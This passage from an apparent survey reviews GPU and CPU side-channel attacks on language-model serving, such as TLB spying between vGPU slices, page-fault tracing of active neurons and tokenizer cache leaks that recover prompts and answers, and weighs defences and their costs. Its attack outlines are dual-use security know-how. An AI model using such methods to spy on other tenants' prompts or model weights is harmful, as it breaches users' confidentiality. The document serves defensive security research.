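4. It records the accesses for a private prompt and uses the map to turn them back into text.

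The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across several model families, whereas the attacks on shared GPUs could not recover a prompt's exact text. A tokenizer leaks text before the GPU receives anything, so CC mode on the GPU should make no difference to this attack, as long as the tokenizer runs inside the CVM.

*OTRO* proposes oblivious memory for the tokenizer, so that its pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the text. Customers could also tokenize prompts on their own computers, which would avoid the lookup on the server, but any server software that turned the answer back into text would still need protection.

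The host can recover more if the model runs on the CPU. In *SparSEEty* (2026), Jo, Park and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a serving system that saves time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons. Page faults revealed which neurons were active for each token. The attackers compared these patterns with those produced by a copy of the model, trying the most likely words first.

Monitoring 100 first-layer neurons was enough to reconstruct both prompts and answers inside a TDX machine, with a BLEU score above 0.95 (BLEU measures overlap with the original text from 0 to 1). The monitoring slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%. When the victim had fine-tuned the model with a private LoRA adapter, the attackers needed to monitor 400 neurons. These results don't apply to a model that runs entirely on a GPU in CC mode, because its weights are in GPU memory, where the host cannot block pages in this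 way.

In *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues also recovered answers without controlling the host. They targeted the lookup that converts a model's output tokens back into text. On a laptop or desktop, they ran an ordinary program on the same CPU core as the victim. The program detected when the victim ran the conversion code, then checked which parts of the core's cache the lookup had displaced. Many tokens left similar traces, so they trained a language model to infer the most plausible text.

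| Attack | What it recovered | Tested inside a CVM? |
|---|---|---|
| *CounterSEVeillance* | Keys and one-time passwords | Yes, on AMD SEV-SNP |
| *TDXRay* | Prompts | Yes, on Intel TDX |
| *SparSEEty* | Prompts and answers from a model on the CPU | Yes, on Intel TDX |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | Answers | No |
| *I Know What You Said* (2025) | Prompts and answers | No |

The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* would need changes to work on a CVM. It detects the lookup through a software library that the spy and the victim share in memory, but a CVM keeps its own copy in private memory. A malicious host could probably use page faults to detect the lookup instead.

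Intel has tried to prevent single-stepping, which would make attacks on TDX less precise. But *TDXploit* (2025) describes a way around the improved protection that single-steps correctly more than 99.99% of the time. In its notice on *TDXRay*, AMD describes that attack's techniques as already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. According to Hornetz and colleagues, most confidential computing deployments also exclude such side channels, which leaves application developers to deal with them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists leakage during token-by-token generation as one of six open problems for the field.

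### Power readings and neighbouring tenants

Even if the GPU reports no power readings in CC mode, the host's owner can meter the server's power supplies or the whole rack, and no GPU setting can prevent that. The meter measures the total power drawn by everything connected to it, but an owner who knows which GPUs are idle could probably tell when a busy one starts and stops. No one appears to have measured what this reveals about a model in CC mode.

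Attacks on CPUs provide a precedent. After earlier attacks read power from registers inside Intel processors, Intel added a way to filter those readings. In *OOPS!*, Mishra, Arya and colleagues instead attacked SGX and TDX remotely with out-of-band readings, which come through a separate management path.

Other tenants are the remaining observers. Since August 2025, NVIDIA has supported several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. They may still share a memory controller, the condition for the attack in which Song and colleagues estimated the length of answers from another GPU. Song and colleagues did not test CVMs, and two features of CC mode could weaken the attack:

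- **The spy's buffer.** The spy's GPU has to read pinned main memory directly. NVIDIA's release notes describe pinned memory as unsupported in CC mode, so a spy in another CVM might not be able to take the measurements. A spy in an ordinary virtual machine on the same server would not have this problem.
- **The victim's traffic.** In CC mode, the victim's GPU writes to bounce buffers. If the driver keeps reusing a small area for them, the delay should be slight, because Song and colleagues found almost no effect from writes to a small region. But the CPU must also decrypt and copy the data, which creates memory traffic that their experiments did not include.

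Encryption should not prevent attacks that measure congestion on a shared PCIe switch either, since encrypted data takes up at least as much bandwidth as unencrypted data. This is also untested in CC mode.

### Which channels are open in which setting?

In the table, "shared GPU" means time-slicing or MPS, and "whole GPU" means one GPU per tenant without CC mode. In the first three settings, the observer is another tenant, except in the last two rows, where it is the host. In CC mode, the observer may be either. "Open" means researchers have demonstrated a leak or obtained the readings on at least one system, not that every system leaks.

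| Channel | Shared GPU | MIG | Whole GPU | CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance counters | Closed by NVIDIA's default; open if an administrator allows access | Closed by the same default | Open for NVLink counters on V100s: *NVBleed* | Closed, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU memory use | Open: Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Closed: programs see only their own instance | Closed (inference: separate virtual machines) | Closed to queries from the host in NVIDIA's reference design |
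| Delays to the spy's own kernels | Open: Kim and colleagues | Open on Hopper: *Behind Bars* | Closed (inference: no other tenant's kernels) | Closed (same inference) |
| GPU L2 cache | Open: *Invalidate+Compare* | Closed in tests: *Behind Bars* | Open if tenants can access each other's GPUs: *Spy in the GPU-box* | Closed (inference: one tenant per GPU) |
| GPU address translations | Open: *SPARLEAK* | Open on Ampere: *TunneLs for Bootlegging*; closed on Hopper, according to NVIDIA | Closed (inference: one tenant per GPU) | Closed (same inference) |
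| Page migration on Grace Hopper | Untested | Open: *PAGE404* | Untested | Untested |
| Power and temperature | Open: Chaudhuri and colleagues | Open for board power: Fu and colleagues | Untested between tenants | Untested |
| PCIe congestion | Open: Side and colleagues | Open: Miao and colleagues | Open behind a shared switch: Tan and colleagues | Untested |
| Delays in main memory | Untested | Untested | Open for models that keep writing to main memory: Song and colleagues | Untested |
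| Size, timing and headers of CPU–GPU transfers | Open: the host can read the data itself | Open: same reason | Open: same reason | Open in part on the H100: Gu and colleagues |
| CPU activity of the serving software | Open: the host can read the data itself | Open: same reason | Open: same reason | Open on Intel TDX: Hornetz and colleagues; open for other software on AMD SEV-SNP: Gast and colleagues |

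## How exposed are real deployments, and which defences are worth their cost?

Most of the attacks between tenants require the spy to use the victim's GPU or another GPU in the same server. Whether a stranger can do so depends on how the operator shares its hardware.

### Who shares GPUs, and what providers promise

Google's container service, GKE, offers time-slicing, MPS and MIG. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says MIG provides hardware isolation, while the other two provide only software isolation. It says time-slicing isolates address spaces, performance and errors, which is a stronger claim than NVIDIA's own description makes. It also says that time-slicing sets no limit on how much memory each program takes. It recommends time-slicing for uses such as testing and prototyping, where full isolation may be unnecessary. Alibaba Cloud's *Work with GPU sharing* describes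 two modes, one with a hard limit on each container's memory and one without.

These promises cover whether one program can crash another, slow it down or use up its memory, but not whether information can leak between them. In a container service, however, programs sharing a GPU usually belong to the same customer, so such a leak matters mainly if that customer lets outsiders run code.

Strangers are more likely to share a GPU when a provider sells slices of it as separate virtual machines.

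| Provider | GPU | Smallest slice | Promise about isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A10 | One-sixth | "strong, hardware-backed security boundary" |
| AWS | L4 | One-eighth | None in the announcement |
| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | One-eighth | None in the announcement |

The Azure entry comes from Microsoft Azure's *Choose the right size for your workload*. AWS introduced its GPU slices in July 2025, mainly for graphics but also for machine learning research (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*). Google released a preview of its own in March 2026. Lohmeyer (2026), in *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, recommends half a GPU for running language models.

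Azure and Google both use NVIDIA's vGPU software, which gives each virtual machine its own part of the GPU's memory but makes the machines take turns on the cores. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) showed that on an A10, the GPU Azure shares this way, one virtual machine can spy on another through the shared TLB. The spy fills the TLB with its own entries before the victim's turn, then checks how many the victim displaced.

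Filling the last level of the A10's TLB would take 64 GB of memory with CUDA's usual 2 MB pages, but a slice of an A10 typically has 4 to 12 GB. Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through a graphics interface uses 64 KB pages, which reduces the requirement to 2 GB.

They trained a classifier on recordings from their own virtual machine (VM) and used it to identify which of 100 websites a victim in another VM was viewing. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. They did not test neural networks. NVIDIA decided the problem was not a bug, but told them that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. Azure's boundary may protect the contents of a tenant's memory, but the A10 results show that customers worried about side channels should not rely on it.

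Research clusters also divide GPUs between jobs. NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing* describes how the Run:ai scheduler gives each job a fraction of the memory and time-slices the cores. An attacker on such a cluster is a colleague or someone using a colleague's stolen account, and may be able to request a particular server.

On a desktop, the programs sharing the GPU usually belong to one person. A malicious program can often read that person's files directly, so it has little need for a side channel. A web page has much less access. Kim and colleagues concluded that TimeSlice-Sandwich would not work from a web page in practice, because browsers may optimise away its empty loop and lack a suitable clock. They cite two attacks that worked through WebGPU, a browser interface to the GPU. One recovered keystrokes and an encryption key, and the other identified websites.

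The largest models rarely share a GPU with other customers' workloads because they fill whole servers. A model with 400 billion 8-bit weights needs 400 GB of memory, or five 80 GB GPUs, not counting the KV cache. High-end GPUs may not be available in small numbers. For example, AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists GB200 GPUs only in groups of 36 to 72.

### Landing beside a chosen victim

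No published attack appears to have placed a spy on the same cloud GPU as a victim chosen in advance. Jin and colleagues assumed that the spy already shared the victim's GPU. The researchers who tested MIG on Puzl Cloud obtained three instances of one A100 through separate accounts, but they controlled all three.

The best evidence that such attacks are possible in real deployments comes from CPUs. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a leak between tenants on Google Cloud Run, a public service that runs customers' containers on servers Google chooses, in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*. They note that cloud vendors had doubted whether attackers could get onto the same server as a victim and overcome the noise there.

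An attacker can improve the odds of sharing a GPU with the victim by renting slices on more GPUs. If a provider has 1,000 sliced GPUs of the right type and places tenants at random, an attacker with slices on 100 of them has a 10% chance of sharing the victim's. Real placement is not random, and if the provider fills one GPU before starting on the next, an attacker who rents a slice just after the victim may do much better. The attacker could then confirm the match by sending requests to the victim's public service and checking whether the side-channel readings change.

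Jin and colleagues argue that a GPU side channel should be less noisy than one on a CPU, because fewer tenants share each chip and they tend to leave as soon as their expensive work is done. But these conditions also make a particular victim harder to reach. An A10 cut into six slices has only five places beside the victim, available only while the victim is renting. Finding the right GPU may therefore be the hardest part of the attack, though an attacker content to spy on any neighbour can skip it.

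### What a busy service hides

Large services usually process many requests together, which would keep the spy in Gu and colleagues' attack from matching answer lengths to prompts. Many serving systems also let new requests join as others finish, which would probably make it hard to tell when any one answer ends.

Content is harder to recover when a batch mixes requests from different users. For example, a classifier trained on medical questions might be applied to a batch in which one user asks about asthma, another writes code and a third translates a contract.

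Splitting a model across several GPUs can still leave it exposed to side channels. A common method divides each layer among, say, eight GPUs. Each GPU does an eighth of the work but runs the layers in the same order, so a spy on any one of them could see much the same timing pattern as if the model ran on a single GPU. The GPUs also have to exchange results over NVLink, and in *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues used that traffic to identify training programs. The main protection is that such a model normally takes up all of its GPUs, leaving no room for a spy.

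Most published attacks on prompts and answers assume a much simpler service that handles one request at a time. Fu and colleagues used a batch of 16 conversations, but they arranged it themselves.

Batching protects the model's identity less, because every user's request passes through the same layers. But batch size affects how long each kernel runs. Gu and colleagues assumed a fixed batch size, so an attacker facing a busy server would probably need recordings at many sizes.

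### What the defences cost

Few researchers have measured how much slowdown their proposed defences would cause. "None" in the last column means that no such measurement appears to exist.

| Defence | What it removes | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU for each tenant | Contention inside the GPU | None for GPUs; over ten times the price in a CPU comparison |
| Restricted or coarser telemetry | Direct readings of counters, power and memory | None |
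| Turns of fixed length | Differences in how long the victim runs | None |
| Clearing the TLB after each turn | Traces of the victim's memory accesses | None |
| *GPUGuard* | Contention between programs running at the same moment | 8–23% when active, zero otherwise |
| Telekine's fixed schedule | Timing differences between launches and copies | 10–22% for training image networks |
| Footprint flattening | Differences in how many memory pages the victim uses | None |
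| Merging kernels | Separate kernel launches | None as a defence |

**Exclusive allocation** is the most thorough of these defences, and its cost depends on how much of the GPU the tenant can use. A tenant whose model keeps a whole GPU busy pays nothing extra, while one who needs only an eighth still pays for all of it. For CPUs, *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) puts the cheapest dedicated servers from AWS and Azure at $323 and $444 a month, over ten times the cost of running the same work on a shared serverless platform. A tenant with exclusive use of a GPU may still share the server's main memory or PCIe switches with other tenants.

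**Restricted telemetry.** Hiding power readings and counters should hardly slow anyone's programs, though users lose tools for finding faults. The restriction works only if the tenant cannot undo it. Kim and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues, in *Leaky DNN*, got around NVIDIA's limit on counters by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, then spied on another virtual machine that shared the GPU. A cloud provider therefore has to enforce the limit from the host, and even then a spy can time its own work.

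NVIDIA's vGPU software already includes two schedulers, equal share and fixed share, that could hide how long each tenant runs. According to NVIDIA's *vGPU Features*, the default best-effort scheduler moves on as soon as a virtual machine has nothing to do. TimeSlice-Sandwich exploits the same behaviour between ordinary programs. Equal share and fixed share instead leave the GPU idle for the rest of the turn. If four virtual machines share a GPU and only one has work, that machine can use nearly all the GPU's time under best effort but only a quarter under equal share, so its job could take four times as long. Equal share also recalculates each machine's portion when a virtual machine starts or stops, which a spy could notice. Fixed share avoids this. No one appears to have tested either scheduler against an attack.

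Neither scheduler would stop the attack by Jin and colleagues, because the victim's traces stay in the TLB after its turn. They suggest that vGPU could clear the TLB after each turn, but expect this to be too slow for practical use. By default, vGPU schedules 480 turns a second when there are fewer than eight virtual machines, and the next machine would have to look up its address translations again after each clearing.

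*GPUGuard* (2019) lets programs share the GPU until a classifier detects suspicious contention, then separates them. It detected every attack in its tests but also flagged 8.5% of harmless cases. If every false alarm caused the full slowdown of 8% to 23%, harmless programs would lose only 0.7% to 2% of their speed on average. Even when active, the system was 69% to 96% faster than making programs take turns.

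But *GPUGuard* protects programs that run simultaneously, as under MPS, and strangers rarely share a GPU that way. Kim and colleagues think detectors that count hardware events would probably miss TimeSlice-Sandwich, because its empty loop causes little contention. They suggest a detector could instead look for a program that repeatedly launches identical short kernels. Jin and colleagues propose that tenants watch for unusual TLB misses and pause or move their work when they find them. Neither team reports how many false alarms its method would raise.

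Padding can hide the length of an answer, but it takes a lot of extra computation. If a service's answers average 200 tokens and it runs 500 decode steps for every request, it does two and a half times as much decoding as it needs. Rounding each answer up to the next multiple of 100 adds about 50 steps on average, or 25%, but still reveals the length to within 100 tokens. Padding is easier to justify when answers vary little in length, such as for a classifier that always returns a few words.

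Cheng and colleagues merge kernels to make models faster, so using this as a defence takes engineering work but does not reduce speed. Power readings or the victim's total running time could still reveal the length of an answer. Gu and colleagues instead suggest that a tenant rent a second MIG instance and issue random memory barriers from there. This would avoid slowing the model directly, but the tenant would pay for an instance that does no useful work.

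### A shared cluster, a cloud and a secret model

The administrator of a shared cluster should first keep the counters restricted, hide power readings from ordinary users, and let each job open only the GPUs assigned to it, since these measures add little overhead. MIG is a sensible default for small jobs from different groups, since it stops many more attacks than time-slicing does. Jobs with confidential data or unpublished models should get a whole GPU, or a whole server if they keep exchanging data with main memory. Padding and random noise are hard to justify on a cluster where most users trust one another.

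A cloud that sells GPU slices has a harder problem, because its customers have no reason to trust one another and control the software in their own virtual machines. It can restrict telemetry from the host and offer fixed-share scheduling to customers who will accept slower work. It could also put slices rented by the same customer on the same GPU, though this would leave some slices unsold. None of these measures closes the TLB channel on an A10. The provider should say plainly that its isolation promise does not cover side channels, and recommend whole GPUs to customers with sensitive work.

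For a provider serving a secret model, exclusive hardware is usually the best value. A large model needs whole GPUs anyway, and a company with the money to train a private model can normally afford unshared ones. The provider should use whole servers where it can, so that no other tenant shares its memory controller or PCIe switch. If it rents the servers, the cloud host is the main remaining observer, and CC mode is worth using because it stops the host from simply copying the weights. These measures, along with keeping malicious code out of the provider's own software, are a better use of money than disguising the timing of every layer.
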